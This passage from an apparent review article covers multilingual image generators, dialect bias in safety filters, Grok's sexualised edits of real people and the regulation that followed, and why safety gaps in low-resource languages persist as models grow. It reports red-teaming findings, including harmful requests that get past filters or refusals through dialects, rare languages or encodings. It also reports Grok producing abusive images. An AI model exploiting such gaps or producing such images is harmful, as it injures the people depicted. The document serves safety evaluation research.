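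Derakhshani and colleagues trained NeoBabel on several languages from the start. It has 2 billion parameters and builds on Gemma 2, a multilingual language model from Google. A separate model wrote detailed English captions for most of the training pictures, and machine translation turned many of them into Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian. This expanded 39 million pairs of pictures and captions to 124 million. The table shows how well NeoBabel and two larger models followed long, descriptive prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

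| Model | English | Chinese | French | Hindi | Persian | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| BLIP3-o, 8 billion | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| NeoBabel, 2 billion | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

On a translated version of GenEval, NeoBabel scored 0.75 and BLIP3-o 0.64. Like NeoBabel, Janus-Pro and BLIP3-o build on multilingual language models, but their developers trained them to draw mainly from English prompts. A model that can read Hindi therefore doesn't automatically learn to draw from Hindi prompts, much as text models don't transfer all their abilities between languages. NeoBabel scored lower than both other models on this test's English prompts, though it matches BLIP3-o on the original GenEval. The models differ in size and training data, so it's hard to say whether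 the extra languages caused the lower English score.

A simpler option is to translate every prompt into English first. Derakhshani and colleagues report that NeoBabel is 2.8 times as fast as such a system and uses 59 percent less memory. They also argue that translation loses the meaning of words with no English equivalent, such as the Dutch "gezellig", which combines cosiness and good company. But NeoBabel's Dutch training captions are machine translations from English, so the word may rarely appear in them as Dutch speakers use it.

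## Harmful requests to image generators

Image generators that follow prompts closely are also better at producing violent or sexual images when asked. Newer generators can often handle long, vague or non-English requests that produced nonsense in older ones. Developers therefore depend on filters around the generator, but some filters misjudge English dialects, and none can determine from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to an edit.

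### Generators that understand more

Leng and colleagues compared two diffusion models with five multimodal generators, all open models with their external filters switched off. They used 1,184 prompts meant to produce sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political pictures. Some prompts came from a site where people share generated images, and others from abusive posts on the message board 4chan. An automatic classifier labelled the resulting 82,880 pictures safe or unsafe.

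The multimodal generators mostly produced more unsafe pictures. The table gives the average percentage for three of the seven models on 30 long, descriptive prompts. The second column shows what remained after the team added an output filter. The last column is for the same prompts in Chinese, without the filter:

| Model | English | English, with output filter | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
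| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 20.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Janus Pro (multimodal) | 61.3 | 44.3 | 19.7 |

The output filter removed only about a quarter to a third of the unsafe pictures from these models. For TokenFlow, another multimodal generator, the rate of unsafe pictures on these prompts stayed at 30.0 percent with the filter.

Leng and colleagues suspected that the diffusion models did better partly because they understood less. They took 50 of the 4chan prompts with complicated wording and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. Then they counted pictures with damage such as black patches, illegible text or meaningless pixels. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures at a rate of 80.0 percent for the unsafe prompts and 75.5 percent for the harmless ones. The Turbo version's rates were 66.0 and 66.5 percent. No multimodal generator exceeded 4.5 percent on the unsafe prompts.

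The harmless prompts caused almost as much damage, so the harmful words can't have been the main reason for it. The classifier labelled 99.4 percent of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, so nearly all of them improved the model's safety score.

A rough correction is possible. Let *d* be the share of damaged pictures and *r* the share of intact pictures that are unsafe. If all damaged pictures count as safe, then

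measured unsafe rate = (1 − *d*) × *r*.

With the output filter on, the measured rate for the full set of 4chan prompts was 2.7 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and between 10.0 and 14.7 percent for four of the multimodal generators. If 80 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures were damaged, *r* is 2.7 / 0.2, or 13.5 percent, about the same as for those four. Correcting for damage raises the Turbo version's rate only from 1.4 to 4.1 percent, so damage doesn't fully explain its lower rate. The correction is probably too large for both versions, because the team chose the 50 prompts for their difficult wording and the other 450 may have caused less damage.

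The two diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures from Chinese prompts for the same reason. They returned damaged or unrelated pictures, much as GPT-4 in 2023 often failed to understand harmful requests in Hmong. Giving these models an encoder that handles Chinese would probably remove this protection, even if the developer added no harmful pictures to the training data. Janus Pro did produce unsafe pictures from Chinese prompts, but only about a third as often as from English ones, so the language barrier may have lowered its rate too.

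The difference between the two designs is less consistent than the main results suggest. The first classifier agreed with human labels on 89.2 percent of a sample of 400 pictures, and a second, which the team used to repeat the scoring, agreed on 73.5 percent. By the second classifier's scores, the multimodal Janus produced fewer unsafe pictures than both Stable Diffusion models on the long prompts and on the shorter ones they were based on. FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion model added later, produced unsafe pictures for 49.0 percent of attempts on the shorter prompts, compared with 39.0 percent for Janus. A multimodal design therefore doesn't by itself make a generator less safe. Safety seems to depend on how much of a harmful request the generator understands and what its developer has done to stop it from drawing the result.

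The study also can't show how the leading commercial products behave. The only closed model tested was the old DALL·E 2, and the researchers couldn't switch off its built-in filters, so its very low rates reflect those filters as much as the model itself.

Better understanding can also make fake pictures harder to recognise. On pictures made from ordinary photo captions, one open detector identified more than 81 percent of those from the two Stable Diffusion models as fake, but only 47.8 percent of those from Janus. Most of this gap came from the detectors' training data. Another detector, trained on pictures from all seven models, was more than 90 percent accurate on each. But longer, more detailed prompts lowered its accuracy on TokenFlow's pictures from 93.4 to 79.9 percent, while its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's stayed near 99.7 percent.

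### Prompt filters and English dialects

A prompt filter can block a request before the generator runs, but it checks only the words, and the same scene can be described in many kinds of English. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested whether dialect affects the result. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts.

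They tested three filters. NSFW-T is a small open classifier, LatentGuard compares a prompt's encoding with those of known harmful concepts, and OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service. The table gives percentages:

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, harmless flagged | NSFW-T, harmful caught | LatentGuard, harmful caught | OpenAI, harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 71.6 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
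| African American | 32.4 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 73.2 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English, a variety influenced by Spanish, almost three times as often as harmless prompts in standard English. OpenAI's filter had almost no false alarms in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in most of the dialects than in standard English. In Jamaican English, its detection rate was 4.6 percentage points lower, a relative drop of about 15 percent.

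For African American English, NSFW-T caught 16.5 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and flagged 16.8 points more of the harmless ones, much as it would with a lower threshold. The difference between the two rates therefore hardly changed. For Chicano English, that difference fell from 56 points to 32, so the filter was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Jamaican English, it rose to 65 points.

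LatentGuard flagged more harmless prompts in three of the five dialects than in standard English. In African American English, for example, it flagged 8.1 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent in standard English. This is a stronger complaint than that it over-flags harmful prompts in dialect, as Kim and colleagues describe it, since catching harmful prompts is the filter's purpose.

More than a third of the harmful prompts ask for company logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors, which a general-purpose filter for harmful content may not be designed to block. This could partly explain the low catch rates of OpenAI's filter, but it doesn't affect the comparison between dialects, because each dialect prompt has a standard English original.

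### Dialect or mere oddity

A filter might react to dialect simply because the text looks unusual. To test this, the researchers added random spelling mistakes to each standard prompt until CLIP's encoding of it had moved as far from the original as the encoding of the dialect version. They then subtracted the effect of the mistakes from the effect of the dialect:

bias gap = change with dialect − change with typos.

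The NSFW-T filter's false alarm rate rose by 28.17 points when prompts were written in Chicano English and fell by 0.12 points when they had typos instead, a gap of 28.29 points. The filter flags anything that scores above 0.5. A harmless request for a picture of a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

This is good evidence that features of the dialect, not just its oddity, cause the false alarms. The evidence is weaker for the missed harmful prompts in Jamaican English. The dialect lowered the catch rate of OpenAI's filter by 4.60 points, but typos alone lowered it by 2.79, so unusual spelling could explain more than half of the drop. The control is also limited because it matches the two kinds of text by their distance in CLIP, and one may be more unusual than the other in a filter with a different encoder.

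No native speakers checked the dialect prompts, which is a larger limitation. A second model translated all of them back into standard English, and an automatic judge found the same content in 98.5 percent of cases. This is evidence that the meaning survived, but GPT-5.4's Jamaican English may still have more dialect features than a real speaker would type.

OpenAI's filter also caught fewer harmful prompts in regional varieties of German and Arabic. It caught 31.9 percent in standard German but 24.1 percent in Bavarian, and 27.7 percent in standard Arabic but 25.2 percent in Egyptian Arabic.

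### Where the problem enters

The image network contributed little to the problem. Without safeguards, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced images with similar harm scores from dialect and standard prompts. The average differences were at most 1.9 points on each of the two main scales, which both have a maximum of at least 100.

Two safeguards that act inside the generator differed widely in how often they over-censored harmless pictures. PromptGuard attaches a learned safety signal to the encoded prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the picture away from a set of unsafe concepts as the generator removes noise, much as a negative prompt does. The researchers counted a harmless picture as over-censored if the safeguard made it match the request much less well. With PromptGuard, the share of over-censored pictures rose from 20.2 percent for requests in standard English to 49.8 percent for those in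 Chicano English. With Safe Latent Diffusion, it stayed below 1 percent in every variety. The measure is coarse because a change in style or layout can also make a picture match less well.

Safe Latent Diffusion treats dialects more equally than PromptGuard, but it also prevents far fewer unsafe pictures, which leaves less room for differences between dialects. Among standard English prompts that had produced unsafe pictures without a safeguard, 61 to 66 percent still did so with Safe Latent Diffusion, depending on the dialect they were paired with. With PromptGuard, the figure was 12 to 14 percent.

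### Retraining with balanced data

To find the cause of the false alarms, Kim and colleagues retrained the kind of network that NSFW-T uses, with different mixtures of training prompts. They kept the total number of prompts constant and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Training prompts | Average gap in false alarms, in points | Accuracy for the worst group, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 11.5 | 68.2 |
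| 99.5 percent standard, 0.5 percent dialect | 5.2 | 84.6 |
| 99 percent standard, 1 percent dialect | 0.1 | 99.5 |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.0 | 99.95 |

A "group" here is one variety of English combined with one label, such as harmless prompts in Chicano English. The gap almost disappeared once dialects made up 1 percent of the training prompts, so a developer may need far fewer dialect examples than if every group had an equal share.

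When only 0.5 percent of the prompts were in dialect, training the network on equal numbers of prompts from each group at every step reduced the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points. A more complicated method, which also focuses on the group with the highest error, reduced it to 2.9. Results varied so much between runs that none of these differences is reliable.

The near-perfect scores also suggest that the test was easy. All the harmless prompts came from photo captions and all the harmful ones from a separate collection, so the network could have scored well partly by learning to tell the two collections apart. Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones would be a harder test, as with the text filters discussed earlier. GPT-5.4 also translated both the training and test prompts, so a filter that handles its Chicano English perfectly may still misjudge Chicano English written by people in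 Los Angeles.

### Grok's image editing

Filters that read only the prompt also do not check the photographs that users upload. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter pictures of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes edits that undressed children or placed them in sexualised positions. It cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

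Computer Weekly reports on a study by the research organisation AI Forensics, which used 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. People in "minimal attire" were in 53 percent of the images, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. The figures don't show how many of the people were real or had consented.

These requests needed only a photograph and a few plain words, with no jailbreak, rare language or elaborate description. The same words can be harmless or abusive depending on the photograph. A request for swimwear is harmless for an invented character but may be abuse when the picture shows a classmate. A filter that checks only the prompt can't distinguish the two, and an output filter that looks for nudity may pass both.

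There is no public technical account of which check failed, or whether Grok had a suitable one. The available evidence mostly concerns how its owners managed the risk. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit that accuses its developer, xAI, of omitting industry-standard guardrails. X had also published three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle concludes that the guardrails were removed or never built. This is plausible, but it rests partly on allegations that no court or regulator has yet confirmed.

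### What X changed

On 14 January, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes X as saying it had introduced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block covered both paying and non-paying users, but only in places where such images are illegal. The same request could therefore fail in one country and succeed in another, so the block is more a legal restriction than a change in what the model can do.

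Later reports suggest that the measures were incomplete. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material that was still on Grok's platform. This is evidence about moderation more than about the generator, because old pictures can stay online after a generator stops making new ones. A Reuters investigation cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) found that Grok itself still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article doesn't date those tests, so they can't show how Grok behaved in October, when the article was published.

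### What regulators did

Malaysia had restricted Grok nationwide by 12 January (Daily Sabah, *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*, 2026). The same day, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have internet providers block the site (Ofcom, 2026). California's attorney general also opened an investigation into X and xAI that month, according to The Media Leader.

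The European Commission (2026) announced its own case on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. The case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the network. X's risk reports did not mention Grok, which is directly relevant to the case. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in those reports because it is either part of X's service or closely enough connected to it.

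The British law fits chatbots badly. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, although X was not. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography. Ofcom may therefore be able to investigate a company for spreading a picture but not the company that generated it.

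Ofcom also arranged an audit in February and March, in which its researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open on 14 October, with no findings yet against X. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content. It had discovered that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X, but this was not directly related to Grok, and X fixed it.

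Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that in July the British member of parliament Jess Asato asked the court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. Unlike Ofcom's case against X, the order would address the generator itself.

The EU has since banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they can offer such systems in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban may not cover every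 edit that puts someone in a bikini, though such edits were a large part of the complaint against Grok. Vergnolle doubts that more rules were the best answer, because the EU still hadn't decided its existing case against X by early December.

### Checks that see the photograph

A monitor that inspects uploaded pictures as well as the prompt, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT Images 2.5, could detect that a request for swimwear refers to a photograph of a child, which a filter that checks only the prompt would miss.

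Even such a monitor can't establish whether an adult has consented. A clothing shop editing pictures of its own models and a stranger editing a colleague's holiday photo may send nearly identical requests. The developer can block that kind of edit for all real people, which also blocks the shop, or allow it and rely on users to tell the truth. The Reuters tests of Grok showed a much simpler failure, because the users had said that the subjects did not consent.

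## Why the gaps persist as models grow

Larger models trained on more text get better at nearly everything, including low-resource languages and unusual or malicious prompts, but they often still do worse on these than on ordinary English requests. The gaps have several causes, and size helps with only some of them. No amount of training can reveal whether the person in a photograph agreed to an edit, though most of the other failures look more fixable.

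### Unequal amounts of text

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The lower the probability it gives to the correct next token, the higher the loss. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as the training text grows, roughly as

*A* × *D*^(−*b*).

*D* is the amount of text, and researchers estimate the constants *A* and *b* from many training runs. Suppose another language has the same constants but only a share *s* of English's text. Its reducible loss is *A* × (*sD*)^(−*b*), and dividing this by the English loss gives

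*s*^(−*b*).

*D* has cancelled out, so the ratio is the same however much text the developer collects. If the language has a thousandth of English's text (*s* = 0.001) and *b* is 0.1, the ratio is 1000^0.1, or about 2. The table starts with an English loss of 1 and then multiplies the text in both languages:

| Text in both languages | English | Other language | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
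| At the start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 10 times as much | 0.79 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| 100 times as much | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The gap between English and the other language halves, but the ratio stays the same. In the last row, the other language has only reached the level where English began. Someone could use these numbers to argue either that the gap is closing or that it persists.

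Collecting more training text does not eliminate rare facts. A web collection twice the size has roughly twice as many mentions of both Einstein and a village doctor. The doctor may then appear often enough for the model to learn about them, but the new text also introduces other people who appear only once.

The ratio of reducible losses depends heavily on the exponent *b*. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) reports 774 training experiments and fits the formula to six languages separately. For models trained on a single language, *b* ranged from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French, with English at 0.41. If *b* were 0.4 for two languages, the one with a thousandth of the other's text would have about 16 times the reducible loss. Since *b* differs between languages, real ratios also change somewhat with scale. The Swahili estimate is doubtful because the fit puts the unavoidable loss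 at zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict Swahili perfectly.

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to the constant ratio. It covered more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 languages from five language families. When a family made up a share *p* of the training text, its loss was proportional to *p*^(−*γ*), and *γ* was the same at every model size and amount of text. The exponent *γ* ranged from 0.068 for Germanic languages to 0.131 for Indic ones. An Indic share of 25 percent therefore raises the loss on Indic text by about 20 percent, compared with training on Indic text alone, however large the model is.

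This supports the derivation, but He and colleagues fitted the formula only to shares of 25 percent and above, far more than any low-resource language has. The formula also can't be exactly right, because it multiplies even the unavoidable loss. Under the formula, a family with a small share would have a higher loss than its own unpredictability explains, even with unlimited text and an unlimited model.

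The derivation is too optimistic in assuming that text in both languages grows at the same rate. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion English tokens and 770 million Swahili tokens, about 0.03 percent as many. Developers can compensate by repeating text. In the team's multilingual mixture, English makes up 5 percent of the training tokens and Swahili 0.72 percent, so in a run of a trillion tokens the model trains on the same Swahili text about nine times. It learns less from each successive repetition. If English text grows tenfold while the other language gets no new text, the gap in the table widens from 1.00 to 1.20 and the ratio rises to 2.5.

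### Help from other languages

Text in one language can help a model learn another, so Longpre and colleagues replace *D* with an effective amount of text that includes other languages but gives them less weight. Suppose each English token counts as 1 percent of a token in the language itself (an invented figure). In the example, English then adds 0.01 to the effective share, ten times the 0.001 from the language's own text. The total is 0.011, and the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

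If the discount stays the same, the ratio is constant at every scale. But Longpre and colleagues found that transfer improves as models grow. If each English token came to be worth 10 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.3. Larger models can therefore close part of the gap even if the proportions of text never change.

To measure transfer, the team compared 2-billion-parameter models trained on equal amounts of two languages with models trained on one. A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hurt. Most languages hurt each other, though less if they shared a script. Pairs with a shared script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for the rest. In larger models, the worst pairs scored closer to zero. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

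These averages probably understate the benefit for low-resource languages. The team measured scores directly only among ten languages with a fair amount of text, such as Russian and Vietnamese, and estimated the rest from other experiments. Languages with plenty of their own text gain less from text in other languages.

Languages can help each other even when they belong to different families, contrary to what He and colleagues assumed. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on text that was half Chinese. Nearly all the rest was Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other. Neither language belongs to the same family as Chinese, but Japanese shares much of its vocabulary with Chinese, and the model trained on Japanese predicted Chinese considerably better.

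Cao and colleagues' formula replaces a language's share with the sum of all languages' shares, each weighted by how much that language helps the language in question. It predicted losses more accurately than He and colleagues' formula. But it still raises this effective share to a fixed power, so a given shortage increases the loss by the same proportion at every model size. Cao and colleagues' largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the largest commercial models.

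### Competition for space in the network

Languages also have to share a network's limited number of parameters. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues called this the "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). When they trained models of the same size on more languages, going from 7 to 15 helped, especially for low-resource languages, but accuracy declined after that. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 71.8 percent with 7 languages to 67.7 percent with 100. Enlarging the network made a 30-language model as accurate as the 7-language one, but a larger 100-language model was still less accurate.

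If the main cause were languages competing for space in the model, larger models would solve the problem. Longpre and colleagues estimate that serving four times as many languages without making any of them worse requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language needs 32 percent less text because the languages help each other. Training takes 3.8 times as much computation, an increase almost in proportion to the number of languages. This is substantial, but a large company could manage it.

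Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found that adding languages hardly harmed a model's English. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, each time using 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. When the other languages had their natural shares, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages got more than their natural share, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this rise to the poor quality of much of the text in rare languages, which the model then sees more often.

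The two studies can be reconciled by looking at each language's share of the training data. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each new one took up a lot of the network's capacity. When shares instead reflect how much text exists in each language, the 400th language adds so little that it takes almost no capacity from the others. But the model also learns little of that language, so a developer can avoid the curse of multilinguality by mostly neglecting the languages it adds.

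Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether training on more English makes models worse at other languages. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English. The models did not get worse at those languages even when English made up 60 percent of the text. When they fixed the total amount of text, so that English replaced other languages, performance in those languages began to fall once English passed about 40 percent. So models do worse in a language when they have too little text in it, and making the network bigger doesn't add any.

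Training after pretraining can help and takes much less compute. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding languages at this stage generally improved Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, except the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Low-resource languages gained most, while high-resource ones levelled off.

### Average error and the worst case

Pretraining lowers the average loss over all tokens, so a language with few tokens hardly affects that average. Suppose 99.9 percent of the tokens are English, with a reducible loss of 1, and 0.1 percent are in a language with a reducible loss of 2. The average is 1.001. Halving the loss in the smaller language lowers the average to 1.000. Reducing the English loss by a tenth of a percent has about the same effect, so the training objective does not favor improving the smaller language.

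Developers can change this by choosing how much weight to give each language, then using He and Cao's formulas to calculate the best mixture of text. So the neglect of small languages is partly a choice, although weighting can't create new text.

For safety, an average is the wrong target altogether. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, went back to results from the XSafety test and added each model's lowest score among the languages tested. A score of 100 means that every response was harmless:

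| Model | Average | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 |

ChatGPT was safer than PaLM-2 on average but less safe in its worst language. Vicuna's average doesn't show its score of 18.4 in Bengali. These models are old, but the problem doesn't depend on their age. Even the lowest score is too favourable, because the test covers only ten languages and an attacker can try others.

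Safety training has a similar weakness. Once a model refuses 99 percent of the harmful training examples, teaching it to refuse the last 1 percent improves its training score very little, but those remaining failures are what an attacker looks for.

### From misunderstanding to compliance

Growth can also make a model less safe in a language for a time. In the first of three stages, the model doesn't understand a harmful request and replies with nonsense or something irrelevant. In the second it understands and complies, and in the third it understands and refuses. If *u* is the chance that the model understands a request and *r* the chance that it refuses one it understands, the share of harmful answers is roughly

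*u* × (1 − *r*).

The table gives invented figures for three generations of a model in one language:

| | Understands | Refuses if it understands | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Second generation | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Third generation | 95% | 98% | 2% |

The second generation is slightly better at refusing than the first, but it gives seven times as many harmful answers because it understands much more. This happens if comprehension spreads to a new language before refusal does. There is good reason to expect that order, because pretraining includes whatever text is on the web, while the Frontier Model Forum says that safety training outside English is rare and limited to a few high-resource languages. Yong and colleagues examined 24 leading models with published developer reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described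 safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

The 2023 tests of GPT-4 fit this account. It answered more harmful requests in Zulu than in Hmong, which it often misunderstood, and almost none in Italian. But the tests compared the three languages at a single time, so they don't show any language moving between stages. Encoded requests are better evidence of such a change, since GPT-4 answered far more of them than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Image generators may go through a similar change when they stop returning damaged pictures that are mistaken for safe ones.

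This account would be wrong if refusals rose as fast as comprehension in languages that had no safety training data. A model would then go straight from not understanding harmful requests to refusing them, and harmful answers would never peak. This is possible because refusal can transfer between languages, and transfer seems to improve with model size. A test would give the same requests, written by native speakers, to models of different sizes from the same family. It would measure separately whether each model understood the request, whether it refused, and whether its answer was harmful.

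Some results limit how far the account applies. Grok gave the most harmful answers in English, the language it presumably understands best, so comprehension doesn't guarantee that a model reaches the third stage. The account also doesn't predict that closed models would be more cautious in Korean than in English, as they were. The account works best for languages with little text, in models whose safety training was mostly in English.

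### Too little testing

Developers are slow to fix weaknesses that nobody measures. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the main professional society for language technology. They searched the abstracts for "safe" or "safety" and discarded 28 percent as unrelated to the safety of language models. Of the remaining papers from 2020, six covered only English and one covered another language or several. In 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 covered another language or several.

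Yong and colleagues describe this as a widening gap because English's lead grew from 5 papers to 83. As with the loss, the ratio gives a different impression from the difference, since the share of papers covering other languages rose from 14 percent to 23 percent, though the 2020 share rests on a single paper. Chinese, in second place, still appeared in only about a tenth as many papers as English. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages and so can't have examined any of them in much detail. Half of the English-only papers never mentioned which language they studied.

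The search terms will have missed some papers on subjects such as hate speech. The review also leaves out the big machine-learning conferences, but Yong and colleagues chose the venues they covered because they expected them to be the most diverse, so the imbalance elsewhere is probably worse.

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief suggests that safety testing is still limited. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Most languages have few speakers, so the share of people left out is smaller than these figures imply, but an attacker can use a language with few speakers as easily as any other. Tests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. To test for these in another language, a developer needs people who know both the subject and the language, and they are scarce.

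The brief also says it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the models, the filters around them, or both. Developers need to know which, because a better filter won't help users who run an open model without one. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led joint tests with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The judge models' ratings differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is a high-resource language, so a lack of text can't be the only reason that judge models fail.

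At a summit in February 2026, governments and companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, one of the two being about testing in more languages and cultural settings. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), participants will collaborate on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages. The commitments are voluntary, and participants can choose their own evaluation methods. The commitments could make the gaps easier to see, but developers would still have to train their models to close them.

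### When larger models do worse

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes 11 such tasks, collected through a public contest in 2022. In one, the model had to end a well-known saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. The altered riddles that newer models get wrong pose much the same problem. The paper also attributes inverse scaling to easier tasks hidden inside the real one, misleading examples in the prompt, and undesirable patterns copied from the training text.

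Many of these trends didn't hold in larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and three colleagues at Google tested the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered in the largest models, and on one it improved. They suggest that a medium-sized model is just capable enough to do the easier task instead of the intended one, while a large model can avoid this mistake. The three-stage account predicts the same pattern for safety, with the worst results in the middle. McKenzie and colleagues also report trends that improved first and then reversed, so a trend across small models, whether up or down, is poor evidence about much larger ones.

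A larger model can also improve in some languages and get worse in others. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compares two sizes of the encoder CLIP by measuring how well the image regions each picks out for a prompt agree across languages. With the larger version, agreement rose for Arabic and Chinese, which have a lot of text in the training data, and fell for Basque and Luxembourgish. The gap between high- and low-resource languages widened from 0.114 to 0.143. Size may not be the whole cause, because the two versions differ in other ways and some high-resource languages also got slightly worse.

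In the agent tests by Caciolai and colleagues, the largest Qwen 3.5 model completed 31.6 percent of tasks in English but 9.2 percent in Hindi and 10.0 percent in Japanese. In a smaller experiment, letting models reason for longer narrowed the gap between English and other languages only slightly, even at the highest setting.

### Gaps that are closing

"Persistent" is arguably the wrong word for many of these gaps. Han and colleagues tested models on translation and scored them by errors, so lower is better. Gemini-3.7-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna did best, with 2.4 for high-resource languages of Southeast Asia and 3.5 for low-resource ones. In the low-resource group, Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.8 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.6. The best models still make more errors in the low-resource languages, but fewer than many people would have thought possible a few years ago. On another task, scored by overlap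 with a reference text, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 37.4 in English and 36.2 in the low-resource languages.

Models also understand many languages nearly as well as English. Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave five models the same material and questions in different languages. Across 16 languages, quality averaged 0.077 lower than in English but only 0.016 lower than in Portuguese. Most of the loss therefore came from switching from English to any other language. The loss was larger in lower-resource languages.

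Scores may understate the ability of even small models. Bajpai and colleagues calculate in *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) that four models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters kept 50 to 80 percent of their accuracy when the language changed.

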